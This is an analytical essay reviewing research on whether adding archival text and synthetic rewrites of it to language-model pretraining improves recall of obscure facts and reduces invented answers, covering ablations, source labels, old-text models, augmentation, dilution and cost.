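The team then ran 28 Norwegian-language tasks, grouped them into nine skills and added up the skill scores. The table shows the change in that total and the score for one of the skills, world knowledge.

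| Text added to the from-scratch base model's training | Change in total score | World-knowledge score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 41.10 |
| Everything (extended corpus) | +6.73% | 43.40 |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% | 41.85 |
| Newspapers | +6.37% | 41.55 |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% | 41.06 |
| Fiction books | −1.40% | 39.74 |

Adding newspapers raised the model's total score by 26 points, almost as much as adding all the material together, but world knowledge rose by less than half a point. The total combines very different skills, including translation, varied vocabulary and comma placement. Norwegian grammar and usage rose by 20 points and translation by 11, while four other skills fell. Adding newspapers improved the model's written Norwegian, which is useful, but it isn't the improvement that someone hoping for fewer invented answers wants.

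The subset models also lack a proper control, because no model received 10,000 extra steps on ordinary text. They had 16 percent more training than the base model they are compared with, so part of any gain could come from the additional training. The number of passes over the data also differed between subsets. At about two tokens per word, 10,000 steps would cover the newspapers twice and the fiction four times, but all the books and newspapers together less than once.

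The comparison between the two from-scratch core models is much better, because both trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. But the extended corpus adds more than the publishers' text. About 15 billion of its 42 billion additional words are foreign-language text and code, which the team added to keep the proportions of the languages constant. Wikipedia alone grew from 1.0 to 2.8 billion words, and some of the 2.3-point gain in world knowledge may well come from that increase.

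For the models that started from Mistral, the gain turned into a loss:

| Starting point | World knowledge, base corpus | World knowledge, extended corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 41.10 | 43.40 |
| Random weights, with instruction training | 41.18 | 44.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.27 | 51.51 |
| Mistral 7B, with instruction training | 54.98 | 53.09 |

de la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral had already trained on a lot of text, so more text of any kind may add little, or its undisclosed training data may have overlapped with the Norwegian material. Either could explain a gain of zero, but neither explains a loss very well. The table of scores also includes Mistral 7B itself, with no Norwegian training, and it got 58.86 on world knowledge, more than any of the models built from it. My guess is that continued pretraining made the model forget some of what it knew,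 and that the extended corpus made it forget slightly more. The differences are small enough that chance could also be responsible, and the team says that the gap between the two Mistral-based models needs a significance test.

Mímir's tests of nine skills do not measure invented answers about thinly documented topics. The closest one combines social bias with a test of common misconceptions, which by definition are widely written about. On that skill, the extended corpus lowered the from-scratch model's score by 2.5 points and raised the Mistral-based model's by 3.4, the reverse of the pattern for world knowledge. The project's oldest newspapers and books, its nearest equivalent to an archive, were out of copyright and therefore in both corpora, so Mímir tested the effect of adding modern publications to them.

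The obvious next step would be to ask the two from-scratch models a few hundred questions about obscure Norwegian local history and count the wrong answers. Only the library and its partners could do this, because the agreement with rights holders keeps the models trained on their works private.

### Yandex's new mixture

Yandex ran a cleaner experiment on a much larger scale, though archives were only a small part of it. It was an ablation study, which changes one component at a time to see what each contributes. The company trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used an older mixture and an older design. The second changed only the mixture, the third also changed the architecture, and the fourth also changed the training settings.

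| Test (in Russian) | Old mixture | New mixture | New mixture and architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardMultiQA (hard factual questions) | 51.2% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| Law | 38.0% | 44.7% | 49.7% |
| Medicine | 55.3% | 59.2% | 57.9% |
| Encyclopedic questions from WikiWebFacts | 76.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |

The new mixture improved all 13 scores the company tracked and accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement in their average. This is strong evidence that a developer can improve factual recall by changing the training text, without changing the model's size or the length of the training run.

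Yandex's results are much weaker evidence about archives, because the whole training mixture changed in one step. It includes books, news, legal codes, medical textbooks and text that OCR software extracted from scanned documents, but also web pages, scientific papers, code and a lot of synthetic material. Mathematics and programming scores rose too, which old books probably don't explain. Yandex attributes most of its gains on factual questions to augmentation and to collecting and keeping more of the useful web pages. The law score then rose another five points when the architecture changed but the text did not, so even a gain in recall of specific facts isn't necessarily due to the text.

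The ablation scores are also accuracy scores, so they don't show whether the model invents fewer answers. HardMultiQA lets testers count abstentions separately from wrong answers, and those counts for the old and new mixtures would be very useful.

### Removing one source at a time

To find out what a particular source contributes, a researcher can leave it out, train the model again and see what gets worse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of this kind. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of two standard corpora, C4 and the Pile. They removed one type of source from some versions of the Pile, then measured the models' performance on 30 sets of questions.

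Books and varied web text helped most. The best models used all the sources, even ones with little obvious relation to the questions, and adding more books and web pages often helped more than collecting text on the target subject. The comparison with subject-specific text is only weak evidence against adding a specialized archive, because Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each question set before testing it, and many of those sets supply a passage that contains the answer. Their results mostly measure how well a model reads, which it can learn from good books on any subject.

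Retraining a model to test each source is expensive, so some researchers have tried a shortcut called unlearning, which adjusts a finished model's weights until it performs badly on one kind of text. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model scored 7.2 percent on Natural Questions after unlearning books, 17.8 percent after unlearning economics papers, and 18.3 percent after unlearning C4's web pages. Unlearning the programming language C brought the score down to 5.9 percent, even though C code contains few answers to trivia questions. The procedure probably damages the model in ways that have little to do with the facts in the removed text, so I wouldn't use it to estimate an archive's value.

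Where text is scarce, a small source can matter a lot, so its share of the documents is a poor guide to its value. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a corpus of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, tests this by continuing a multilingual model's training on the corpus with one group of sources left out. Without Wikipedia, which is 0.7 percent of the documents, the model's score for spotting names in text fell from about 20 to 10.3 percent. Without radio news, which is 35.6 percent of the documents, it fell only to 13.0 percent. Digitized books and government reports are 0.6 percent of the documents but supply 35 percent of the distinct word forms. Of these, 2.2 million appear nowhere else, and some are probably OCR errors. Spotting a name is also very different from knowing facts about who or what it refers to.

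*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) is the most recent study and the most careful. It examines a model that knew facts from English and then had continued pretraining in Persian, to measure how much of its ability to answer in Persian came from the Persian text. Removing the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer was not enough, probably because the model also linked names that appeared in different sentences of a document. The researchers then removed text about the subjects more broadly, 8.5 percent of all the Persian tokens, and recall dropped. When they instead removed a random 7.8 percent as a control and kept the text about the subjects, recall stayed almost the same.

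This is the kind of control that Mímir's subset models needed, and the result is encouraging for archives because it ties the improvement to the documents that contain the facts, not to the quantity of text. It is another reason not to cut newspaper pages into very small segments, which could separate a shopkeeper's name from the report of his bankruptcy. The researchers also raise the possibility that repeatedly seeing a name in Persian sentences that contain little information about the person may weaken what the model had learned about them from English. That should worry anyone adding a directory or a passenger list.

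### Source labels

Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to give a court register more weight than a forum post, though people who want archives in the training data often hope it will. Most corpora give the model no indication of where a document came from. The simplest fix is to name the source, place and date in a heading.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the clearest evidence that labels can help. They trained small models on invented biographies, so they could calculate exactly how many bits of information each model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and at least 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Mixing in low-quality text made the models store much less of the useful knowledge, but putting a label such as "wikipedia.org" at the start of the useful documents limited the damage.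 The models learned from the text, without being told, that documents with that label were worth learning.

In this experiment, text is worth learning if its facts recur, and low-quality if they appear about once. A model can learn this distinction from prediction alone, because storing a fact lowers its later loss only if the fact recurs. Whether the fact is true makes no difference. An archive is full of facts that appear only once, so by this measure it is low-quality text. Adding one could therefore slightly reduce how much the model remembers of everything else, and a label reading "Provincial Archive" might teach the model to learn less from the text it marks. I don't know of anyone who has tested this, but it seems to me a real risk, and another reason to repeat an archive's facts in new forms before labelling it.

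Developers have started to use labels on real text. In one recipe, each document's web address comes before its text, and the training loss counts only the words of the document. The last 10 percent of training uses plain text, because a model trained only on labelled documents does worse when a user asks a question without a label. *KoCo* (2026) describes more detailed labels, with tags for the source, the type of content and how stable the information is. Small models trained with these tags did better on most tests than models trained without them.

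The source tag doesn't seem to be the reason. The average score was 53.48 with all three tags, 53.43 without the source tag, 53.46 without the content tag and 53.32 without the stability tag. *KoCo* presents this as confirmation that every tag contributes, but the source tag's 0.05-point difference could easily be noise. The tests are also poorly suited to this question because they mostly cover school science and everyday physical common sense, where it makes little difference whether a fact came from an archive.

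So there is some evidence that labels help a model select what to store, but none here that they help it tell true claims from false ones. I would still add them, because a model that has learned the Soviet commission's report on Katyn under the heading "Soviet Special Commission, 1944" at least has the material to attribute the report's claims to the commission. An easy way to test whether it would do so is to train one model on a set of documents, some of them false, with headings and another on the same set without them, then ask each model "What did the report say?" and "What happened?"

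The headings themselves have to be right, which is harder than it sounds, as the makers of the 1913 model discovered.

### Models trained only on old text

A few groups have trained models only on old text, partly so that historians can study the language and assumptions of a period without hindsight. These models are a useful limiting case because archival text makes up 100 percent of their training mixture.

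Luo and colleagues trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from Harvard's Institutional Books, making 2.59 passes over the corpus. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

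talkie was about as good as its twin at understanding language and handling numbers, but worse on tests of knowledge. Roughly half of the gap disappeared when the developers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They suspect that the rest comes from bad OCR and from differences in subject matter. The OCR part is plausible, because in a separate experiment they trained models on old texts in several transcriptions. With conventional OCR, a model reached only 30 percent of the performance that human transcriptions gave for the same computation, and with simple automatic cleaning it reached 70 percent. An archive's share of the tokens in a mixture may therefore greatly overstate its share of what the model learns.

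Both old-text models did surprisingly poorly on events from before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries, kept those that a modern model could explain and date, and asked each old-text model what each event was and when it happened. The 1913 model gave the right year and some correct detail for 0.9 percent of the events before its cutoff, and for 6.2 percent after instruction training. For talkie, the figures were 2.9 and 34.5 percent. These events were important enough to appear in a timeline of their century, so the models would presumably do much worse on a fact from a single provincial newspaper.

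Instruction training adds few facts, so most of the jump in talkie's score probably comes from the model learning to produce what it had already stored, as in Calderon and colleagues' test of stored and recalled facts. A little modern knowledge may also have contributed, because the developers used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. The test has the usual flaw of not distinguishing a wrong answer from "I don't know", so we can tell how little the old-text models recall but not how much they invent. The developers have published the twin, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page describes as provided for controlled comparisons, so someone could find out by asking both models about obscure events before 1931.

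The wording of a test also affects scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose, so that people baked biscuits at the hearth instead of cookies. The 1913 model's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Longpre and colleagues had found a milder effect with web pages only a few years apart. Models did worse when the training text was older or newer than the test, and fine-tuning did not make up the difference. Tests written only in modern English may therefore underestimate what a model has learned from old newspapers, although most of its users will type modern English.

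Old-text models also make errors of period. Their developers try to exclude everything written after the cutoff but don't entirely succeed. An earlier, smaller version of talkie, when asked about the US president in 1936, correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office more than two years after its training text was supposed to end. But it said his presidency lasted from 1933 to 1937, and it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, though Congress passed both in 1933. A few stray documents apparently gave the model enough information to answer confidently but not correctly. I find this the most instructive mistake in the literature on old-text models, because a small archive could easily have the same effect on a subject that the model previously knew nothing about.

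Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes. The library's catalogue dates a periodical by the year its series began, so volumes published decades later passed the date filter. In a mixture with source labels, the same records would label an article about the 1960s with a date before 1913, and the model would learn the wrong date along with the facts. A developer should date periodicals by individual volume, or leave them out.

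The other problem is bias. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, and it said no and argued for segregation. It also described women as intellectually inferior to men. Levine and colleagues had warned that the model reflects the values of its texts and can produce offensive output. Polay and colleagues object that this presents the views of a mostly white, male and elite group of published authors as the views of 1930. Much of what other people thought was never printed, and most of the handwritten sources that libraries have scanned have no transcription. (The article is partly a personal grievance. Farr had raised the make-up of the corpus with two of talkie's developers five months before the release, and felt that they weren't very interested.)

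I think they are right about talkie, but the objection applies less to an archive that makes up 1 or 2 percent of a modern mixture. The rest of the text contains plenty of argument against segregation, and later training discourages such answers. Sparse topics are the exception, because when the only document about someone is a police report or a hostile newspaper column, no other text balances it. A Cuban court sentenced the tobacco grower Candelario Villafaña to two hundred lashes, and a model that learns the archive perfectly can reproduce the court's opinion of him but very little else about him.

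## How to make rare facts stick once they are in the corpus

Many people in an archive appear in only one document, and a model trained on that document once usually can't answer questions about them. No other originals exist to collect, but a developer can have a language model rewrite the document in many forms. This method, called augmentation, can greatly improve recall of obscure facts in small experiments. The gains shrink as the collection grows, and rewriting also copies the source's mistakes.

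### What a single reading does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how much a model learns from seeing a passage once and how quickly it forgets it. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo on its usual data. At chosen steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights, based on one batch of text), they added invented passages, such as a description of a government on Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct words in test sentences.

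The gain in probability from each reading faded as the model trained on other text. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains, the change between *t*₁ and *t*₂ steps after the last reading is roughly

Δ*R* ≈ −*a* · log(*t*₂ / *t*₁),

where *a* measures the speed of forgetting. A model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Chang and colleagues infer that there must be a longest useful interval between readings, which they call the learnability threshold. If a fact comes up less often than that, the model forgets each gain before the next one arrives, and longer training doesn't help.

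It may be better to put an archive's rewrites close together near the end of training than to spread them evenly through the run. Yandex's main run used 17.5 trillion tokens in batches of 33 million, or about 530,000 steps, so ten evenly spread versions of a fact would arrive 53,000 steps apart. Chang and colleagues found that a model late in pretraining gains about as much from each exposure as it did earlier, so it should learn the facts about as well despite the delay, and it has less time to forget them. Yandex got much better results from reasoning examples when it saved them for a separate final stage, although reasoning isn't the same as recall. The OLMo experiment didn't vary the spacing, so the benefit of grouping rewrites late remains a guess.

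Models also need many exposures to a fact to learn it. Gaber and colleagues trained 360-million-parameter models on made-up facts and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Larger models need fewer exposures. In the OLMo experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model.

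### Why the same text again doesn't help

The classic evidence against simply training on the same document many times is an earlier study in the *Physics of Language Models* series, which Allen-Zhu and Li published in 2023. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half.

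With one biography per person, the models learned to recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times larger, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, did no better. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single version of each biography, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name. With five shuffled versions, it was right nearly every time as soon as the person's name had appeared. The model trained on single versions had stored something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who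 studied communications at MIT worked at Meta", which doesn't help when someone asks where Anya Forger worked. The date of birth, which always came straight after the name, was a partial exception, and models got it right 33 percent of the time.

Many archival records could teach a model to predict one detail from another without linking either to the person's name. The Havana prison registers, for example, list the same few details for one man after another, so a model could learn to predict a man's fate from his age and offence alone. Changing the order of the sentences is a simple partial remedy. Presenting the same six sentences in five different orders, with no rewording, raised accuracy to 70 percent, while five wordings in a fixed order gave 41 percent. A short program could therefore shuffle the fields of a register and repeat the prisoner's full name in each sentence, without the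 risk of a language model misreading the record.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for later, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent, even with one biography per person. All of these results come from small models and very artificial text, but Yandex cites them as the motivation for its own augmentation work.

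### Active Reading

A model can only reword a short document in so many ways before the versions become nearly identical. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, tried to get around this in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. Their method has three steps:

1. They give a model a document and ask it for strategies that would help someone to learn that particular document. For an article about a historical period, one might be to put the events on a timeline.
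2. The model applies each strategy to the document separately, and each application produces a new text.
3. They train a model on the new texts, with some ordinary web text mixed in.

One version of the prompt is general. A task-specific version mentions a trivia competition and asks the model to list questions covering everything in the document before it proposes strategies.

For the main test, the researchers used the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the result. They repeated the experiment with FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. Except in the last row of the table, the models answered without any documents.

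| What the model trained on | SimpleQA, Wikipedia-based part | FinanceBench, questions that ask for a stated fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, task-specific prompt | 66.3% | 61.5% |
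| Nothing extra, but with the right document supplied | 65.9% | 84.7% |

On the SimpleQA questions, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained one did with the right article supplied, but the untrained model was a base model and not very good at using a document. A larger Llama model, tuned to follow instructions, scored 90.6 percent with the articles supplied. On the financial filings, which resemble archival records more than Wikipedia does, answering from memory remained much less accurate than answering with the document supplied.

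Lin and colleagues think Active Reading has the advantage because its texts overlap much less in wording than the synthetic questions and answers do. In a sample of 100 questions, the synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of the answers, so coverage doesn't explain the advantage.

These scores are optimistic for an archive. Llama had already been trained on the Wikipedia articles, so some of the gain may have come from strengthening facts it had partly learned, whereas the facts in an undigitized diary would be new to it. The method also used an extraordinary amount of rewriting, with more than 600,000 words of new text for each of roughly 6,000 articles, about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. The gains may also have a ceiling. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tested Active Reading and other recipes on a different set of long documents and found that their gains levelled off as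 the training text grew to 700 million tokens.

### Dilution

When Lin and colleagues expanded their collection of articles to 4 and then 16 times its original size, which was still less than 2 percent of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. This is dilution, in which each fact gets a smaller share of the training and the model learns it less well.

Two changes restored the lost recall. The researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 30 times its previous value. They also mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. In a series of runs, they kept 5,000 steps on the original articles while lengthening the whole run from 6,250 steps to 200,000, so the articles' share of the training fell from 80 percent to 2.5 percent. Accuracy was poor in the middle of the series but returned to its original level by the last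 run. The researchers don't know why ordinary text helps.

A wrong answer from the middle of the series shows how a model can learn only part of a document. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the model named Geoffrey Hinton, whom the source article lists as a winner in a different year. ChatGPT made a similarly plausible mistake when it named the publisher of *Der Giftpilz* as the book's author.

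A model can still learn an archive that makes up a small share of the run, provided that the amount of training on the archive doesn't shrink. Keeping that amount constant took 839 billion tokens in the last run, 40 times as many as a run on the original articles alone.

Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to all 6 million articles. They generated 1 trillion tokens, mixed them with 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and trained Llama on the mixture in four passes. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 percent on the full SimpleQA test, up from Llama's 7.3 and above the 17.1 scored by Llama's 405-billion-parameter version. But even if all its right answers came from the Wikipedia-based questions, WikiExpert would have answered fewer than 30 percent of those correctly, less than half the rate in the small experiment. The training also lowered scores on other skills, from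 54.4 to 48.6 percent on a school mathematics test and from 48.0 to 39.4 percent on a programming test.

Yandex saw dilution on an even larger scale. While continuing to train an existing model, it augmented only its most useful sources, mainly Russian-language encyclopedias and a collection of facts built for its search engine. The new text made up 5 to 10 percent of the training tokens. The HardMultiQA score rose by about 6 points in a short experiment, but the gain vanished in much longer runs.

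They got it back by widening the augmentation to the broader collection of factual web pages. They rewrote only about 30 percent of it because rewriting it all would have cost too much. This added about 3 points in a short run. A longer run gained about 5 points, but it also included the company's other corpus improvements, so the whole gain can't be attributed to augmentation.

### Which forms of rewriting work

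Yandex illustrates its rewrites with a two-sentence passage about Saint Petersburg's founding in 1703 and its time as capital, which ended in 1918.

| Rewrite | What it does to the passage | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual | A guide on a riverboat tells tourists the same facts | Kept |
| Stylistic | An imitation of an old chronicle reports them | Kept |
| Questions and answers | A question asks for the century, and the answer also gives the year | Kept |
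| Structural | The sentence starts with the city instead of the tsar | Dropped |
| Alias | "The gray city" replaces the name in one sentence | Dropped |
| Difficult distractors | Other dates from Peter's reign, such as 1700 and 1712, come before the right one | Added later |

The distractors target mistakes like the one about Hinton, where a model confuses closely related facts. Archives contain many facts that are easy to confuse in this way, such as details about successive editors of one newspaper or brothers with the same initials.

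In short training runs on encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers, the original pages alone gave a score of 59.5 percent. Replacing them with questions and answers added only 0.1 points, and replacing them with rewrites added 2.3. Keeping the originals and adding to them worked better, with gains of 3.2 points from questions and answers, 4.6 from rewrites, and 6.9 from both. Several other methods improved results in small tests, but their gains stopped being statistically significant when Yandex combined them or tested them at larger scale.

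These gains are much smaller than the 50-point gap between Active Reading and repetition on SimpleQA, probably in part because Yandex tested facts that many people look up. Repetition alone teaches those facts fairly well, which leaves less room for improvement than there is with obscure facts.

#### Paraphrases and new kinds of text

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why experiments disagree about paraphrasing. The researchers collected 36 documents (computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports) too recent to be in their models' training data. They had language models write nine paraphrases of each document and three "auxiliary views" of it: a blog post, a textbook chapter and an exchange from a question-and-answer site. They then trained models on different combinations, always with the same number of tokens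 about each document.

The table shows results from the test closest to real pretraining, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps on batches of 1,024 texts.

| What the model trained on | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
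| Original, paraphrases and new kinds of text | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New kinds of text only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases added almost nothing. The blog posts, textbook chapters and exchanges helped even with simple facts, although they contained the exact answers less often than the originals did. But the model that never saw the original was worse at completing a sentence with the exact words, so for names and dates the safest choice is probably to mix the original with these other formats.

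Batch size matters because the unrelated text in a large batch keeps a model from overfitting to one document. Lee and colleagues found that with small batches, repeating the original helped for about 20 readings and then did harm, while paraphrases kept helping for about 40. With large batches, repetition did little harm and paraphrases brought little benefit. Batch size could plausibly explain why paraphrases worked so well for Allen-Zhu and Li, who had 96 texts in a batch, but not for Chang and colleagues, who had 2,048. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The biography models trained only on biographies, and in the OLMo experiment word-for-word repetition had an early lead that had mostly disappeared by the end. Commercial developers use very large batches, so simple paraphrasing will probably do little for an archive in a full pretraining run.

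The new kinds of text helped larger models more and gave negligible benefit at 1 billion parameters, which is another reason not to run trials on tiny models.

#### Fact sheets

Models may learn an archive's facts better from varied documents than from a list of facts. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries and corporate documents. Models trained on the fact sheets soon memorized them but improved least at answering questions about the events, while models trained on the varied documents improved most. The fact sheets were also fewer and shorter, so the models saw them more often, and the experiment can't show whether the format or the repetition caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason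 to be wary of training a model on catalogue exports, index cards and passenger lists in their original form.

Accuracy also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of the training text, by nearly as much as on the other questions. Since the models couldn't have learned those facts, some of the improvement must have come from picking up the style of the documents and the kinds of answers that were likely to be right. The invented events may also have resembled one another. A library without a control model trained on similar text could easily mistake such gains for learned facts.

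#### How good the rewriting model has to be

Most of the evidence suggests that a small, inexpensive model can do the rewriting well. In the Active Reading experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 66.3 percent after training on text it had written, and 62.3 percent after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter version. Lee and colleagues compared eleven configurations of rewriting models and found no link between a model's size or knowledge of the subject and how well models learned from its texts. The amount of text it wrote mattered more. However, *Synthetic Mixed Training* reports that larger generators improved document-producing methods by an average of 4.5 percent.

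Lee and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold in highly specialized fields with few resources, where a rewriting model may struggle to understand the source. A small model can probably restate an English newspaper report from 1910, but it may not be able to do the same with an Ottoman court register.

Question-and-answer pairs also need care, because a model can pick up habits from a repeated format. Yandex added synthetic pairs in which every answer about a person's age also gave the dates of birth and death. A single example in the prompt could then mislead the model. After an example that gave Pushkin's year of birth, it answered a question about Turgenev's age with "1818". Yandex rewrote the pairs in more varied styles and contexts and no longer saw the problem on the examples it tested. Using a script to generate questions from a register in a single form would risk the same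 problem.

### Errors that rewriting adds or multiplies

A name that OCR software misreads once does little damage in an ordinary corpus, because a model rarely learns anything from one appearance. Fifty rewrites of the document repeat the misreading fifty times, and the model will learn it about as well as it would have learned the right name. The transcription that turned the Visigothic king Liuva II into "Liuva 11" would produce fifty texts about Liuva 11. It therefore makes sense to pay for checking names and dates in the transcription before paying for rewrites.

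The rewriting model also makes mistakes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) examines doctors' notes, which, like old registers, are terse and full of abbreviations. In the notes that a Llama model rewrote, about 90 percent of the factual claims agreed with the original, but only 59 percent of the original's facts survived. A Mistral model did better, with 97 percent of claims in agreement and 81 percent of facts kept. For notes longer than 2,000 words, the share of facts kept fell as low as 30 percent. Rewriting a note in pieces preserved more facts but introduced more false ones. The models sometimes made up names and dates that the researchers had removed from the originals for privacy. A model may well do the same when a date in a parish register is illegible.

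Yandex's riverboat guide is another kind of invention, but it is harmless in a text about Saint Petersburg because thousands of other documents describe the city. If the only document about a strike is a police report, a rewrite that invents a worker telling the story to a friend adds a witness who never existed to the historical record.

One small test suggests that a model can't catch such errors itself. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model question itself about unfamiliar passages and check the answers against what it already knew. Of 20 passages about real scientific discoveries, 14 passed every check, as did 13 of 19 plausible falsehoods. A model is no better equipped to judge whether an unknown shopkeeper's surname was Provost or Prevost. Rewrites therefore have to be checked against the source. A program can compare the names, dates and numbers in each rewrite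 with those in the transcription and discard any rewrite that adds one. Yandex did something similar with legal text, checking citations and removing incorrect references.

Developers can also train the rewriting model to stay closer to its source. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model rewarded for faithfulness produced rewrites with an average similarity to the original of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for an untrained model. But a similarity score compares the meaning of whole texts, so a changed date would barely affect it.

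Rewriting does not necessarily make models less truthful overall. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared models trained with and without rewritten web pages. Adding the rewrites raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 23.4 to 26.6 percent, and its score on a group of world-knowledge tests from 51.3 to 54.3. Those tests mostly cover facts that appear on many pages, so correct text can outweigh the rewriting errors, but there may be no such text for a fact found in a single letter.

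### What it costs

One trillion tokens for 6 million Wikipedia articles is about 167,000 tokens per article. A library that generated as much for each of a million newspaper pages would need about 167 billion tokens of new text, roughly ten times the amount in the Boston Public Library's whole newspaper release. At the commercial prices the Boston team quoted for its OCR, this would cost between $2.6 million and $8.2 million, although a small model running on the library's own computers would cost far less.

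Boston's newspaper pages, however, average about 11,000 tokens and 56 separate items, while a typical English Wikipedia article has roughly 1,000 tokens. The estimate depends heavily on what the library treats as one article.

| Unit that gets 167,000 tokens | Units in a million pages | New text needed | Times the new text covers each fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A whole page | 1 million | 167 billion tokens | 15 |
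| 1,000 tokens of newspaper | 11 million | 1.8 trillion tokens | 170 |
| A single item, about 200 tokens | 56 million | 9.4 trillion tokens | 850 |

The 850 retellings in the bottom row are far more than a funeral notice needs, and they would take more than half as many tokens as Yandex's whole main training run. But the 15 exposures in the top row may be too few. They are near the bottom of the learning curve that Lu and Zhang measured on tiny models, where 80 percent recall took about 100 exposures, though a larger model might need fewer.

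Rewriting only selected parts of the archive would require less generated text. Advertisements, share prices and reprinted national news take up a lot of space in a provincial newspaper, and few people will ask a chatbot about them. If a tenth of the text concerns local people and events, a hundred versions of that tenth would come to about 110 billion tokens. A model may also get better at recalling facts from the text that isn't rewritten. In the biography experiment, when Allen-Zhu and Li wrote varied biographies for only some of the people, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with a single biography.

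The developer then has to train on all this text. Four passes over 167 billion tokens, as for WikiExpert, would take up 3.8 percent of a run the size of Yandex's, and that space would otherwise go to mathematics, code or more popular facts.

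## Whether a model that knows more invents less

A library that has paid for all this rewriting should end up with a model that answers more questions about its province correctly. Whether the model also invents less depends on what it does with the questions it still can't answer. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × *b*,

where *b*, the bluffing rate, is the share of wrong answers among those the model didn't get right. A model that never abstains has a bluffing rate of 100 percent, so every fact it learns turns a wrong answer into a right one. If a model sometimes abstains, learning new facts could also change how willing it is to guess about everything else.

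### Accuracy and wrong answers across models

SimpleQA figures for four OpenAI models show that accuracy and wrong answers can be only loosely connected. The figures for the first two models come from Wei and colleagues, and those for the other two come from OpenAI.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Bluffing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 69% |
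| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini almost never abstain, so o4-mini, which is 15 points more accurate, has a wrong-answer rate about 15 points lower. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is slightly less accurate than o4-mini, gives only about a third as many wrong answers because it abstains more often. Adding an archive to the training data is unlikely to reduce wrong answers that much. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that the o1 models may abstain more often because they spend longer on each question and can use the time to recognize that they don't know the answer.

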